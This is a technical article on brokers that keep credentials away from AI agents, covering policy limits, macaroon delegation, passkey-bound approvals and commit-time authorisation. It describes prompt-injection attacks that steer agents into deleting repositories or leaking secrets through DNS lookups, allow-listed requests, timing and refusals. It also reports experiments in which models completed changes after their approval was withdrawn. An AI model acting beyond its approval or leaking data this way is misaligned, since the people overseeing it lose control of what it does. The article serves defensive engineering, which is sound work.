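Hartman points out that even if an agent has no GitHub token, it may find one when compromised, whether in a configuration file, in another program's memory or left over from earlier work. It could also use a token supplied by an attacker. A direct request to GitHub with any of these credentials would bypass the broker's checks and leave no entry in its log.

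Hartman reports that companies using similar gateways to control employees' access to cloud services found that blocking other routes in the network worked better than relying on each device to cooperate. The company's firewall should therefore let the agent's machine connect only to the broker and anything else it needs. Hartman also suggests changing the agent's address lookups so that GitHub's name leads to the broker, but this is weak on its own because a program can connect to a numerical address without looking up a name. The lookups also need a filter, because an agent could look up a name that contains stolen text and ends in an attacker's domain, which would send the text to the attacker's server. Vercel applies the same domain rules to lookups as to other traffic.

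The agent must not be able to reach the store of secrets either. Infisical recommends running the agent and the broker on separate machines, because containers on one machine share an operating system kernel, and a single flaw in it could expose everything. CapSeal runs its broker on the agent's machine and assumes that the attacker does not gain administrator rights there. Infisical's arrangement is safer for an agent that runs code from strangers' bug reports. The two machines should still be close together to limit network delay, since an agent may make hundreds of calls in a row.

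An attacker may still be able to send data through a site that the firewall permits. Hartman therefore recommends comparing GitHub's records with the broker's log. A call that appears only in GitHub's records means someone used a credential outside the broker.

### Keeping the decision apart from the secret

Hartman divides the broker into two programs. The first reads the agent's request and applies the company's policy, but has no access to credentials. If it approves the request, it sends a signed decision to the second program, which accepts only these decisions and gets the credential from the store.

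The policy program needs this separation because it processes input that an attacker may have written. A request that exploits a bug in the program should not give the attacker the company's keys. Hartman also requires the program to convert each field to a fixed type before evaluating it, and never to build rules by joining pieces of text, which would expose it to attacks like SQL injection. The agent can give a reason for its request, but that reason goes only into the log, so even a persuasive one has no effect on an automatic decision. It could still sway a human approver who sees it.

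Separating the two programs protects the long-lived keys from bugs in the policy program, the most exposed part of the broker. According to Hartman, compromising one program does not give an attacker the other. However, an attacker who controls the policy program can still misuse the keys by approving any request, which the second program will then carry out. Controlling the second program gives an attacker the credentials directly. The limits on the token at GitHub therefore still have to contain misuse.

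CapSeal uses one broker both to check requests and to hold the credentials, although the broker can consult an outside policy service. Jin and colleagues argue that a single component ensures nothing reaches a secret without passing the checks. A single broker is also simpler to build, but a serious bug in its request-handling code could expose every key. Even a small company could manage two programs running under separate accounts. Hartman's plan for teams of 5 to 50 people has only three components: one to establish identities, one for policy and one that stores and uses the credentials.

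### When calls should stop

When a check is unavailable, a broker can fail open, letting requests through, or fail closed, refusing them. Hartman requires it to fail closed if the policy program, the credential program, the store of secrets or the log stops working. The log matters because, if the broker kept running without it, an attacker could disable the log first and then use the agent unobserved.

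The rules are milder for two failures. If the service that asks people for approval is down, low-risk requests continue and the rest fail. If the identity service is down, agents that already have an identity can keep working until it expires, but no new session can start.

In an emergency, Hartman allows two people together to bypass the policy program. The bypass ends after 30 minutes by default, and a review must follow. It still writes to the log, so it should not help when the log has failed. Hartman includes it partly because staff under pressure might otherwise create an undocumented bypass and leave it open. The fictional company can use strict rules because delaying a bug fix until morning does little harm.

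Other failures should stop only the affected request. LangChain's proxy can request a fresh token from a customer's login service, and it rejects the agent's request if that service returns an error. NVIDIA's proxy rejects a placeholder that it cannot match to a credential. Anthropic's system is more permissive. It sends an unreplaced placeholder to the service, and if it has no credential for an MCP server, it tries to connect without one. Neither behavior reveals a secret, but an agent connected without a login might receive only public information and treat it as complete.

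Programming mistakes can also make a broker fail open. *Never Give an AI Agent a Credential* (Bhinder, 2026) describes adding support for another secret store to Agent Vault. An AI agent wrote the code, and other agents reviewing it found that the broker loaded a token at startup but never validated it, so a bad token would have caused a silent failure later. Bhinder also ran the whole path repeatedly with a real store, including a change of secret, rather than rely on the coding agent's assurance that it worked.

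### Many secrets in one place

The main objection to a broker is that it gathers the company's most valuable secrets into one target. The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM is an example, because that gateway was already close to being a broker. The attackers, a group or campaign known as TeamPCP, planted a credential stealer in LiteLLM's packages. According to Hartman, it took SSH keys, cloud credentials, AI provider keys, database passwords and `.env` files, where programmers often keep secrets.

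Hartman gives no source for the figure of 500,000 affected identities or the estimate that the attackers took more than 300 GB of compressed credentials, so both should be treated with caution. Hartman does cite LiteLLM's security notice for what the stealer collected, but presents the two totals as figures for the TeamPCP campaign, which may have had other victims.

The attack shows that hiding keys from agents is not enough. The malicious code ran inside the trusted program, where origin binding and header checks would not have stopped it. Hartman's separation would have helped only partly. The credential program is supposed to fetch a key, use it and erase it at once, so a thief would not find every key in memory. But code planted in that program could copy each key while it was in use, and Hartman concedes that this brief exposure is unavoidable.

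Still, the stealer also took secrets from loose files unrelated to the gateway. Without a broker, the company would have its keys in places like these, and each agent's machine would need the same protection. A broker gives the company one small program to defend. It should have few dependencies, and the company should review updates before installing them. Hartman also removes its command shell and restricts its outgoing connections. Restricting connections would stop a stealer from sending keys to its own server, but perhaps not from posting them to GitHub, which the broker has to reach.

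The company could also limit what a thief would get by running separate brokers for GitHub and the cloud account. It could keep the private key that creates GitHub's installation tokens in hardware that signs requests without releasing the key. A thief could then steal tokens, which expire within an hour, but not the key.

When the company replaces credentials after a breach, it also has to make sure running agents switch to the new ones. At Anthropic, running sessions pick up a replacement automatically. At OpenAI, an existing sandbox keeps the old credential until the customer starts a new session, and deleting a stored token doesn't cancel it at GitHub or stop the session using it.

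## Limiting which actions the broker will perform

Hiding the GitHub token does not stop the agent from deleting the company's repository. If malicious instructions in a bug report cause the agent to send `DELETE /repos/acme/shop`, and the token permits deletion, the broker attaches the token and GitHub deletes the repository.

The company has to decide which requests the broker will carry out. In Hardy's terms, the agent should get a capability instead of the token's full authority.

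### What each limit removes

The broker can restrict a web request's destination, method, path and, if there is one, body. It can also limit the number of requests and the period in which it accepts them.

An agent restricted to `api.github.com` can still do everything the token allows at GitHub. The HTTP method usually shows the kind of action. GET reads something, POST creates something, PATCH changes it and DELETE removes it. An agent restricted to GET and POST could not send the deletion request above. The path identifies the object, so a rule that allows only `/repos/acme/shop/issues/12` excludes other bug reports and other repositories.

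Infisical's Agent Vault can restrict a service to certain methods and path prefixes. A rule that allows POST to any path beginning with `/repos/acme/shop/issues` lets the agent comment on report 12, but also open new reports and add labels. agentsh's *Policy Reference* describes finer rules, in which `*` stands for one part of a path and `**` for any number of parts. The pattern `/repos/acme/shop/issues/*/comments` covers only comments.

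Two requests with the same method and path can do different things. Depending on its body, a PATCH to report 12 might fix a typo in the report's title or close the report. Body templates like CapSeal's can distinguish between these requests.

A limit on the number of calls stops an agent from repeating a permitted action thousands of times, and an expiry time ends its access after a set period. Agent Vault's sessions can last for 30 minutes, eight hours or seven days, or never expire. An employee can also revoke a session, but by default a running agent may keep its access for up to 60 seconds afterward. At ten calls a second, it could make 600 more calls in that time, so a call limit is useful even if somebody notices the attack immediately.

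There is little experimental evidence on how much these limits help. Jin and colleagues prompted agents to use credentials at the wrong address or to run forbidden commands. All the attempts failed under CapSeal, but they also failed under the two comparison systems, which gave the agent the secret directly. The test therefore can't show that CapSeal's limits prevented anything.

### A policy for the company's GitHub access

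Suppose the software that runs the agent opens a new session for each bug report. For report 12, the broker might use the following simplified policy, which combines features of several products.

| Method | Path | Permitted body | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET | `/repos/acme/shop/issues/12` | None | 20 |
| GET | `/repos/acme/shop/contents/**` | None | 300 |
| POST | `/repos/acme/shop/issues/12/comments` | One text field, up to 2,000 characters | 1 |
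| POST | `/repos/acme/shop/pulls` | Title, description and the two branch names, with `main` as the target | 1 |

The policy applies only to `api.github.com`. The broker refuses any request that doesn't match a row. The session ends after an hour. The number 12 comes from the company's queue of reports, not from the model, so a manipulated agent cannot ask for a session on a different report.

Here is what happens to three requests:

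- The agent sends a POST to `/repos/acme/shop/issues/12/comments` with the text "This is fixed in the next release." The request matches the third row, so the broker attaches the token and forwards it. The agent cannot post another comment in this session.
- The agent sends `DELETE /repos/acme/shop`. No row allows DELETE, so the broker refuses without using the token.
- The agent sends a POST to `/graphql` that would delete a branch. No row includes that path, so the broker refuses.

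The third request uses GraphQL, a second way to send requests to GitHub. Every GraphQL operation goes to the same path, and the request body specifies what to do, so path rules cannot distinguish one operation from another, according to agentsh. Its manual suggests controlling such services by host name alone, but for this company that would let the agent use GraphQL for many of the actions the table excludes. Blocking `/graphql` is safer, but it also blocks harmless queries, including many that GitHub's own command-line tool makes, so the agent may need different tools.

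The order of the rules can also matter, because agentsh applies the first rule that matches. If one rule allows `/contents/**` and a later one forbids `/contents/secrets/**`, the second never takes effect. An entry that has a credential but no rules allows every path. The rules for web services also accept the decision `approve`, but it does nothing yet, so a company that uses it for a dangerous action can't rely on anyone being asked to approve that action.

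Even under a correct policy, the agent could still post 2,000 characters of the company's private code in its comment.

### Limits that remain without the broker

The company can set some of these limits at GitHub itself, which then refuses forbidden requests no matter who sends them. GitHub (2022) introduced personal tokens with more than 50 separate permissions, each set to no access, read, or read and write. The older `repo` permission covered all data in every private repository the user could access. GitHub apps, which the company uses, have similar fine-grained permissions. Deleting a repository requires write access to "administration", according to GitHub's documentation. An agent that fixes bugs does not need this permission, and without it GitHub rejects a deletion request even if someone forgets to write a broker policy.

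The company should restrict the app as well as each token. A thief with the app's private key could request an installation token with all of the app's access, but GitHub will not issue one with more access than the app has.

GitHub's limits also apply to GraphQL. When GitHub (2023) opened GraphQL to fine-grained personal tokens, it kept the rule that a token's owner must also own the repository. But the permissions are broad. Write access to issues lets the agent comment on issue 12, but also edit or close every other issue. Only the broker can restrict the agent to one comment on one issue.

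| Limit | Who enforces it | Does it still apply if someone uses the token outside the broker? |
|---|---|---|
| Only this repository | GitHub and the broker | Yes |
| No deleting the repository | GitHub and the broker | Yes |
| Only report 12 | The broker | No |
| One comment of up to 2,000 characters | The broker | No |
| One hour | GitHub for the token, the broker for the session | Yes, for that token |

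An agent that bypasses the broker without a token can do only what any anonymous visitor can. But if the installation token leaks, whoever obtains it has up to an hour to rewrite bug reports and, if the token includes write access to code, to change files or delete branches. The company can reduce this risk with GitHub's branch protection, which can block direct changes to `main`.

Branch protection is useful even when the broker works. The agent uploads its fix with `git push`, which goes to `github.com` and needs its own policy. The branch name is in the request body, so a rule based on method and path can't distinguish a push to `main` from a push to a new branch.

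### Passing authority to another agent

Suppose the company adds a helper agent that writes replies to customers, and the helper has to post one comment. If the first agent passes on its own token, the helper can also read the code and open pull requests. In an example from *CAPMAS* (2026), a user's token covers both projects and human resources, so an agent that handles only projects also inherits access to the personnel data.

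The usual rule is that a handover may narrow authority but never widen it. *AIP* (2026) explains that in OAuth, only the server that issues tokens can narrow them, so an agent would have to contact that server before each handover.

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) proposed a token whose permissions the holder can narrow without contacting anyone. A macaroon contains a list of conditions, called caveats, and a signature that protects the list. The signature is computed with HMAC, a function that turns a key and a piece of text into a short code. Nobody can feasibly produce the right code without the key, and the code does not reveal the key.

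For the company, a macaroon might work like this:

1. The broker has a secret key *K*. It chooses a random identifier and computes *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier). The first agent receives the identifier and *s*₀.
2. Before handing over the task, the agent adds the caveat "report = 12" and computes *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "report = 12").
3. It adds "action = comment" and computes *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "action = comment"). The helper receives the identifier, both caveats and *s*₂, but not *s*₀ or *s*₁.
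4. When the helper makes a request, the broker starts from *K*, repeats the calculations and compares the result with *s*₂. It then checks the request against both caveats and refuses it if either is false.

The helper cannot remove "action = comment" because it would need *s*₁, which it cannot work out from *s*₂. If it changes a caveat, the signature no longer matches. It can add "report = 13", but the token would then be useless because the report would have to be both number 12 and number 13.

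In an example from the paper, a storage service gives a discussion forum access to blocks 100 to 500 of its data. The forum derives a token for one user that covers only block 235, works from a single network address and expires sooner. A caveat can also require fresh proof from another service, such as proof that the user is logged in or that an auditor has approved the request.

In this design, only a service with the secret key can check a macaroon. GitHub does not accept macaroons, so the company's broker would have to check them and then make the call with its ordinary GitHub token. Macaroons are also bearer credentials, so a thief can use one unless a caveat prevents it, for example by restricting use to a particular network address.

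A macaroon's holder also doesn't have to restrict the token before passing it on. A careless or manipulated agent could pass its own token to the helper without adding caveats. The helper would then have as much authority as the first agent, but never more.

*AgentCap* (2026) adds rules about which kinds of agent may delegate to which others, and how many times. Each agent signs its handover, and the system checks every handover in the chain each time an agent uses the token. If the company revokes the first agent's authority, the token of any agent it delegated to stops working too. The system rejects a request for wider authority as malformed, before checking any policy.

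### Four attacks on a delegation broker

*Delegation Without Trust* tests a broker that issues tokens similar to macaroons. An agent must ask the broker for a new token each time it hands a task to a helper. The token covers only that task and works only for that helper.

The researchers compared the broker with a "default runtime" that they wrote to represent common practice. In it, the first agent has one broad bearer token and passes it unchanged to its helpers, and the model itself decides which actions to allow. The researchers tried four attacks on each system:

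- In the confused-deputy attack, injected text leads an agent to use its legitimate authority for the attacker.
- In the token-theft attack, an attacker copies a token and uses it from somewhere else.
- In the escalation attack, injected text leads an agent to seek or use permissions that its task does not require.
- In the compromised-helper attack, an attacker takes over a helper that has more authority than its task requires.

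All four worked against the default runtime, but none worked against the broker. The researchers then simulated 2,000 random handovers in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised helper could perform all 8,100 in the default runtime but an average of 1.5 with the broker.

The default runtime had no checks outside the model, so an attacker who controlled the model was bound to succeed. The figure of 1.5 reflects the size of the tasks the researchers assigned. If a helper's task needed 50 actions, an attacker could perform 50. The simulation does show, however, that the number of actions available to an attacker need not grow with the size of the company's systems.

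The confused-deputy result is weaker than it sounds. The paper defines this attack as one in which "the agent is authorized; the use is not intended." A broker that checks only authority would allow such an action, so the attack it blocked presumably required an action the agent wasn't authorized to take. For example, if the helper may comment on report 12, an attacker who controls the helper can still choose what the comment says.

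The broker also resisted 11 attempts to defeat its design, such as removing a caveat or using an expired token. In another test, it rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens. However, random guesses have almost no chance against HMAC, and this test would not find a mistake in how the broker interprets a permission. In a further test, a stolen token worked for an attacker who could also present the victim's identity. The researchers expected this, because the design assumes that nobody can fake an identity.

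These results come from about 160 lines of Python that the researchers have not released. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. They used no live model, which is reasonable for finding out what an attacker in full control of an agent could reach, but can't show whether real agents finish their work with such narrow permissions. The broker also treats each action as a pair of tool and resource, so a company would have to translate its GitHub and cloud requests into such pairs without errors.

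The paper's review of existing software may be more useful to the company. The researchers ran LangGraph and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, three popular toolkits for building agents. None had built-in limits on what an agent may do or delegate. MCP's authorisation rules tie each token to one server but do not narrow authority as it passes from one agent to the next.

### One message, but possibly the wrong one

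The policy for report 12 allows the agent to post only one comment, but it does not ensure that the comment is the right one.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves this with a small example. An agent reads its user's calendar and a private reset code, then an email from a stranger. Its task is to send the stranger the calendar if the email asks for a meeting, and a monitor allows it to send one message. The email asks for a meeting but also tells the agent to include the reset code. The agent sends a message with the code before its planned reply. The monitor allows this message because it is within the limit, then blocks the one with the calendar.

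In a second example, the agent sends the calendar before reading the email. The limit is the same, but the agent has used it up before the attacker can influence anything. Dongol proves that no injected instruction to send a message can then leak anything. The proof does not cover instructions to use another tool. For example, the agent could leak a secret in a request to its inbox if the attacker can see such requests.

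Dongol defines security by comparing the agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan under the same limits but never obeys a stranger's text. The real agent is secure if an attacker cannot use injected text to tell apart two possible secrets that no message to the imaginary agent could have told apart. Sending the calendar to someone who asks for a meeting is therefore acceptable, because that is the agent's job. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, verified the results.

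The company cannot reverse the order, because its agent has to read the bug report before answering it. As soon as the agent reads untrusted text, Dongol's more general defence permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could use. This works for any plan if each injected instruction makes only one call and when the model obeys does not depend on secrets or on the monitor's replies. Withdrawing the tools even one step later could let the agent leak private data already in its memory.

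Dongol applies this defence to the 2025 attack in which a public GitHub report led an agent to publish private data. The defence blocks the attacker's pull request, but it would also block one that the user wanted, so the company's agent would be safe but unable to submit its fixes. A less drastic option is to have a person approve the exact comment.

The agent should at least start each report with an empty conversation. Dongol shows that an agent can leak new data if it regains its tools while an old malicious message is still in its context. When the software opens a new broker session for each report, it therefore also has to clear the model's conversation and anything the agent saved from the earlier report.

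All of Dongol's examples assume that every call goes through the monitor and that a trusted program fixed the plan before the agent read anything untrusted. Dongol excludes agents like the company's, whose model chooses every call. The leaks are still a warning, since such an agent could make the same calls, but the safety proofs do not automatically apply to it. The proofs also cover only leaks, so an agent could delete files and still count as secure.

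### How an allow-list can reveal a secret

An allow-list is a list of permitted requests, and even a very short one can leak information. In another of Dongol's examples, an agent may fetch only a newsletter's web address and cannot add anything to the request. If an email tells the agent to send a secret to the attacker's site, the monitor blocks the request.

But the email could instead tell the agent to fetch the newsletter if the secret is 0, and the attacker's site otherwise. The monitor blocks the call to the attacker's site, so the newsletter's server receives a request only if the secret is 0. An attacker who can see whether that request happened, perhaps because they run the server, learns whether the secret is 0. The permitted request looks the same every time, so the leak comes from whether the agent makes it.

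Whether this counts as a leak depends on what the attacker can observe. One of Dongol's definitions compares only runs in which the attacker receives the same number of messages, so it misses the leak. Another also tracks when each step happens, and it detects the leak. A real attacker could easily notice a missing request, so the first definition would be a poor basis for trusting an allow-list.

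If the company replaced free-text comments with a fixed reply such as "Fixed," the agent could still leak private information, though far less than 2,000 characters of free text could reveal. A malicious report could ask the agent to post the reply only if the private code contains a certain password. One permitted comment would then reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question, or more if its timing also carried information, and an attacker could learn more by filing more reports.

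Refusals can leak information too. Suppose a private setting determines whether the agent may use an internal tool. An attacker who sees an error message about that tool learns the setting, even though the call failed. The company should therefore keep the broker's detailed refusals in its own log and give the agent only a general error, which would reveal little if it appeared in a public comment.

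## Getting approval for one exact action

The broker's policy for report 12 lets the agent choose the wording of the comment. This is acceptable because an employee can edit a bad comment the next morning, but deleting a server is harder to undo. Suppose the company lets the agent delete any server labelled "staging" so that it can clean up the test servers it creates. A manipulated agent could then delete all the staging servers, including one that a colleague has borrowed for a customer. A narrower standing rule would hardly help, because the right server to delete is different each time.

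For an action like this, the company needs an operation-bound grant, which is an approval valid for only one exactly specified action. Asking a person makes sense when an action is hard to undo and rare enough for someone to study each request. A reusable permission is better for reading bug reports, which the agent may do hundreds of times a night.

### How SUDP ties an approval to an action

*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, which gives three parties separate roles. The requester is the agent, which proposes an action. The authoriser, here an employee with a passkey on a phone, approves or refuses it. The custodian, here the broker, stores the cloud credential in encrypted form and uses it only after approval. The cloud provider doesn't have to change anything.

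The proposed operation, *o*, is a record with three parts. The first gives the type of action, the stored secret it needs and the details, such as which server to delete. The second names who may redeem the approval and who would receive any secret that leaves the custodian. The third sets an expiry time and the number of times the custodian may perform the action.

Suppose the agent wants to delete a server called `staging-2`:

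1. The agent sends its usual delete request, with a reference in place of the credential. Software outside the agent converts the request into *o*. The custodian chooses a random value *r*, which it will accept only once and only for a few minutes, and sends *o* and *r* to the employee's phone.
2. The phone displays *o*. If the employee approves, the passkey signs β = H(label ‖ *r* ‖ H(*o*)). H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint, and ‖ means joining pieces of text. The label is a fixed string that marks the signature's purpose.
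3. The phone sends the custodian a grant that contains *o*, *r*, the passkey's identifier, the signature and a key *W* that helps unlock the credential. This message must stay secret, because *W* would let a thief with the custodian's stored data decrypt it.
4. The custodian crosses *r* off its list, even if a later check fails. It checks the expiry time and the named redeemer, calculates β again from the *o* it received, and verifies the signature with the passkey's public key.
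5. If everything matches, the custodian unlocks the credential, sends the delete request and returns only the result to the agent.

If an attacker changes `staging-2` to `production-1` after the employee signs, H(*o*) changes and the signature no longer matches. If the attacker resends the old grant, the custodian refuses it because *r* is gone.

An employee can also sign a grant that allows unlimited uses until it expires. Yu and colleagues intend this for low-risk, repetitive work such as reading an inbox. A grant for a deletion should allow only one use.

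### The keys behind the approval

In many systems, an approval is only a message telling a server that already has the keys to go ahead. In SUDP, the approval also supplies a key that the custodian does not have. Four formulas describe the arrangement, where *M* is the custodian's collection of secrets and *K* is a random encryption key:

- *C* = Enc(*K*, *M*). The custodian encrypts the collection with *K* and stores the result, *C*.
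- *y* = PRF(*salt*). Each passkey contains a secret function that turns a random value, the salt, into another random-looking value. Nobody can calculate *y* without the passkey.
- *W* = KDF(*y*; *salt*, label ‖ passkey identifier ‖ version). The phone derives the key *W* from *y*.
- *E* = Wrap(*W*, *K*). The custodian encrypts *K* with *W* and stores the result, *E*.

During setup, the custodian erases *K* and *W* after storing *C* and *E*. When the employee approves an action, the phone recalculates *W*, and the custodian uses it to recover *K* from *E* and then *M* from *C*. Someone who copies the custodian's disk gets *C*, *E* and the salts, which are useless without a passkey.

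Each passkey has its own *W* and its own encrypted copy of *K*, so the company can enrol a second employee without re-encrypting the whole collection. It should enrol a spare passkey either way, because if it loses every passkey, it can no longer open the collection and must get new credentials from each service.

A grant with unlimited uses weakens this protection. To make later calls without the phone, the custodian has to keep *W* until the grant expires.

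### The seven security properties

Yu and colleagues define seven properties. The first four are their conditions for solving the basic problem of letting an untrusted agent use a secret, and the other three concern attacks on the custodian.

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Authorisation verifiability | Every action traces back to an approval by the authoriser |
| Operation binding | An approval for one action cannot authorise a different one |
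| Use boundedness | The custodian stays within the approved time and number of uses |
| Confidentiality under requester compromise | An attacker who controls the agent does not obtain the secret |
| Confidentiality under storage breach | An attacker who copies the custodian's stored data does not obtain the secret |
| Confidentiality under runtime-memory compromise | An attacker who reads the custodian's memory while it works does not obtain the secret |
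| Rotation forward secrecy | A secret stolen in one period does not expose those used before or after it |

They prove all but the memory property. For the first three, they show that an attacker's chance of success is at most

*N*·ε(signature) + ε(hash) + *q*²/2^λ,

where *N* is the number of passkeys, ε(signature) is the chance of forging a signature, ε(hash) is the chance of finding two inputs with the same hash, *q* is the number of requests and λ is the length of *r* in bits. If *r* has 128 bits and the agent makes a million requests, the last term is about 3 × 10⁻²⁷. The other two terms are also negligible for standard signatures and hashes.

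The assumptions outside the cryptography are more likely to fail than the cryptographic ones. The proofs assume a secure channel from phone to custodian and an untampered list of unused random values. They also assume that the record includes every detail that affects what the credential does, that the phone displays the record completely and accurately, and that the custodian carries out exactly the recorded action. The phone and custodian must convert the record to bytes in the same unambiguous way, or two different actions could produce the same hash. No proof assistant has checked the proofs.

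Rotation forward secrecy also depends on the cloud provider. SUDP can replace *K* and *W* by itself, but a thief who decrypts an old copy of the collection still gets a working cloud credential unless the company has replaced that credential and the provider has cancelled the old one.

The memory property needs special hardware because the custodian must decrypt a secret to use it. SUDP decrypts the whole collection, so every stored secret is briefly in memory, including those the action does not need. Yu and colleagues leave memory protection to processors that can run a program in an isolated area, which even the machine's operating system cannot read.

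Yu and colleagues include a table comparing SUDP with ten alternatives, including ordinary bearer tokens and a proxy for Anthropic's agent software. SUDP rates far higher than the others, but the ratings are based on the paper's own definitions and the other systems' public documentation. A cross means only that a system does not establish a property under those definitions, and Yu and colleagues say the table is not a general security ranking.

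In their test, a call through the protocol took 1.21 milliseconds, compared with 0.45 for a direct call. The test used a simulated passkey and did not count the time an employee needs to pick up the phone and read the request. The protocol will still carry out a foolish deletion if the employee approves it.

### What can change between approval and action

An employee may approve a deletion at 9:00 and withdraw the approval at 9:02, before the agent acts at 9:05. Or the approval may stand while the server changes. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, first posted in July, argues that the system should check authority at the last moment when it can still prevent the action. This is called commit-time authorisation, and it covers five things:

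- The approval still stands and covers this exact action.
- The facts on which it depended, such as the server's version, are still true.
- Any earlier steps it required are complete.
- The request has the approved target, operation and contents.
- The task or route that led to the request is still permitted, and nobody has cancelled it.

All five must hold for the same approval. Suppose one employee approved the deletion when the server's configuration was at version 7. After an update to version 8, a second employee approved the deletion but then withdrew that approval. A program that checks these conditions separately might find that the first approval still stands and that the second matches version 8. Both checks would pass, although no current approval covers the deletion at version 8.

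The program must also check the approval and act in a single step. If it checks first and acts a moment later, the approval may no longer be valid by then. A database can prevent this by checking the approval and making the change in one transaction.

That is harder when one service stores approvals and another runs the servers. Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a short-lived, single-use permit for the exact action. The service that makes the change uses up the permit in the same step. If the permit lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε seconds of the true time, the action happens at most τ + 2ε seconds after the permit was issued. A ten-second permit with clocks accurate to one second could work for up to 12 seconds. Withdrawing the approval during that time does not cancel the permit.

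### Evidence from agents and their software

Real products have taken actions that didn't match what users approved. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security notices for flaws, since fixed, in the agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script. In the other 12, nothing changed, but the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments the user could not see. Thirteen of the notices concern OpenClaw, so they don't show how common such flaws are across products.

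Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice when their authority changes. Five models worked through 18 simulated tasks and were told to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. During the task, the experimenter withdrew the approval or changed a condition. The agent received either no signal, a notice, or a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often each agent completed the task with an unauthorised change.

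| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's systems refused some requests. The first column is a little unfair to the models, because in many of those runs they had no way to discover the change. But even when their ordinary tools could have revealed it, they completed more than half the tasks without authority. A status tool helped GPT greatly because GPT nearly always used it, while the other models used it much less. Newer models may check more often, but no model can notice a withdrawal that comes after its last check.

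The same problem appeared in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents. Its approval feature pauses the agent, asks a person and then runs the approved call without rechecking outside conditions. When the experimenter changed those conditions during the pause, LangChain carried out all 28 affected actions. With Santos-Grueiro's check added, the system refused all 28. The agent had no turn between the change and the action, so a more careful model would have made no difference.

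In a coding test, GPT, Fable and Sonnet fixed software bugs and tried to publish the fixes after the experimenter had withdrawn approval without telling them. A server that did not check the approval published all 12 fixes, while one that did published none to the production system. In 11 of the 12 runs with the checking server, the agent then followed its instructions and published to a test system for which it had separate approval, so a refusal does not have to end the task.

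The perfect refusal rates were predictable, because the protected servers enforced the same rule that the experimenter used to score them. The results show that the design can work with existing software, and it added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds. A company could still fail to list the right facts to check.

### When the server's name moves to another machine

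Suppose the employee approves the deletion of `staging-2` at 9:00. At 9:02, a colleague unaware of the approval renames that machine and gives the name `staging-2` to a new one, which a customer is using. When the broker is ready to act at 9:05, whether it deletes the customer's machine depends on what the employee signed.

If the record contains only the name, every check in SUDP succeeds. The hash matches, the signature is valid and *r* is unused. The broker sends the provider a request to delete `staging-2`, and the provider deletes the customer's machine because the record left out the detail that determined which machine would be deleted.

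If the record also contains the machine's permanent identifier, such as `i-0a41`, and the broker puts that identifier in the delete request, the new machine is safe. The provider deletes the old machine even though it has a new name, or returns an error if the old machine no longer exists. This is probably what the employee wanted, but the colleague may have renamed the old machine to keep it.

The safest record also includes the facts behind the decision, such as that `i-0a41` is still called `staging-2` and its configuration has not changed since 9:00. SUDP checks only the grant, so the broker would have to check these facts just before deleting anything. In this case, it would find that the name had moved, refuse the deletion, and ask the employee again.

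One of the OpenClaw flaws was very similar. A user approved work in a particular folder, but the folder's name was a link that somebody could point elsewhere before the work began.

### Applying these checks to cloud infrastructure

*Sovereign Execution Broker*, published in June 2026, describes a broker that makes such comparisons for cloud servers, firewalls and similar systems. A separate admission service first examines the agent's proposal and signs a certificate. These checks are normally automated, but a company could also require an employee's approval before the service signs.

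The certificate contains the operation, the target, the exact settings and the state of the system when the service approved the proposal. It also contains the validity period, the policy version, a single-use number and a revocation number. To cancel all outstanding certificates, the company raises the current revocation number.

Before acting, the broker verifies the signature and compares the request with the certificate. It checks that the certificate is current and unused, and that the provider or the broker can enforce every limit in it. It also looks up the target's live state and refuses the request if that differs too much from the approved state. Otherwise, it obtains a temporary credential, makes the change and signs a record of the result. If the broker crashes when the change may already have happened, it tries to confirm with the provider whether it did. If it can't, it treats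 the certificate as used.

In tests on Amazon's cloud, this process typically added 137 milliseconds to a firewall change that took 85 on its own. Looking up the live state took 85 of the added milliseconds, and obtaining the credential took 47. The broker also rejected every bad request in nine sets of 1,000, which included altered requests, reused certificates and changed targets. Each set tested a rule already in the software, so the tests give little evidence of how the broker would handle attacks its designers had not considered.

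For deleting a server, the remaining gaps matter more than the timings. The broker checks for a new revocation number every five seconds, and in the tests it took up to 5.2 seconds to start refusing every cancelled request. The provider may also return outdated information about a server that somebody has just changed. The server can also change after the broker looks it up, while the broker is obtaining the credential and sending the deletion. Only the provider can close this last gap, by accepting requests to delete a server only if it is still at a specified version.

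Amazon's temporary credentials also last at least 900 seconds, so they can't match the 60-second token in Hartman's example. The broker therefore keeps the credential and sends the request through its own proxy.

Strict comparison can also block requests needlessly. In one simulated workload, the broker rejected 4.2% of requests because something about the target had changed, even if it was only a description or label. Each needless refusal may give a busy employee another request to review, so the company should compare only facts that would change the decision.

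### Three levels of approval

Hartman divides requests into three tiers:

- Low-risk requests that fit the policy and the agent's usual behavior receive automatic approval in less than 10 milliseconds.
- Moderate-risk or unusual requests go to a person's phone, with the agent's identity, the action, its scope and the agent's stated reason. If nobody answers within five minutes, the default is refusal.
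- High-risk requests, including destructive and administrative ones, require a person to approve while the agent waits and to confirm with a passkey or security key. A code sent by text message is not enough.

Deleting a server belongs in the third tier. Since the agent works overnight, it should put the deletion on a list and request approval in the morning, when somebody can check what the server is for. Purchases can have their own signed approvals.

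Hartman's draft requires large organisations to send each request to someone who understands it rather than to a shared queue. This could be the agent's owner, or the finance team for a billing request. If that person does not respond, a backup or the person on call can take over.

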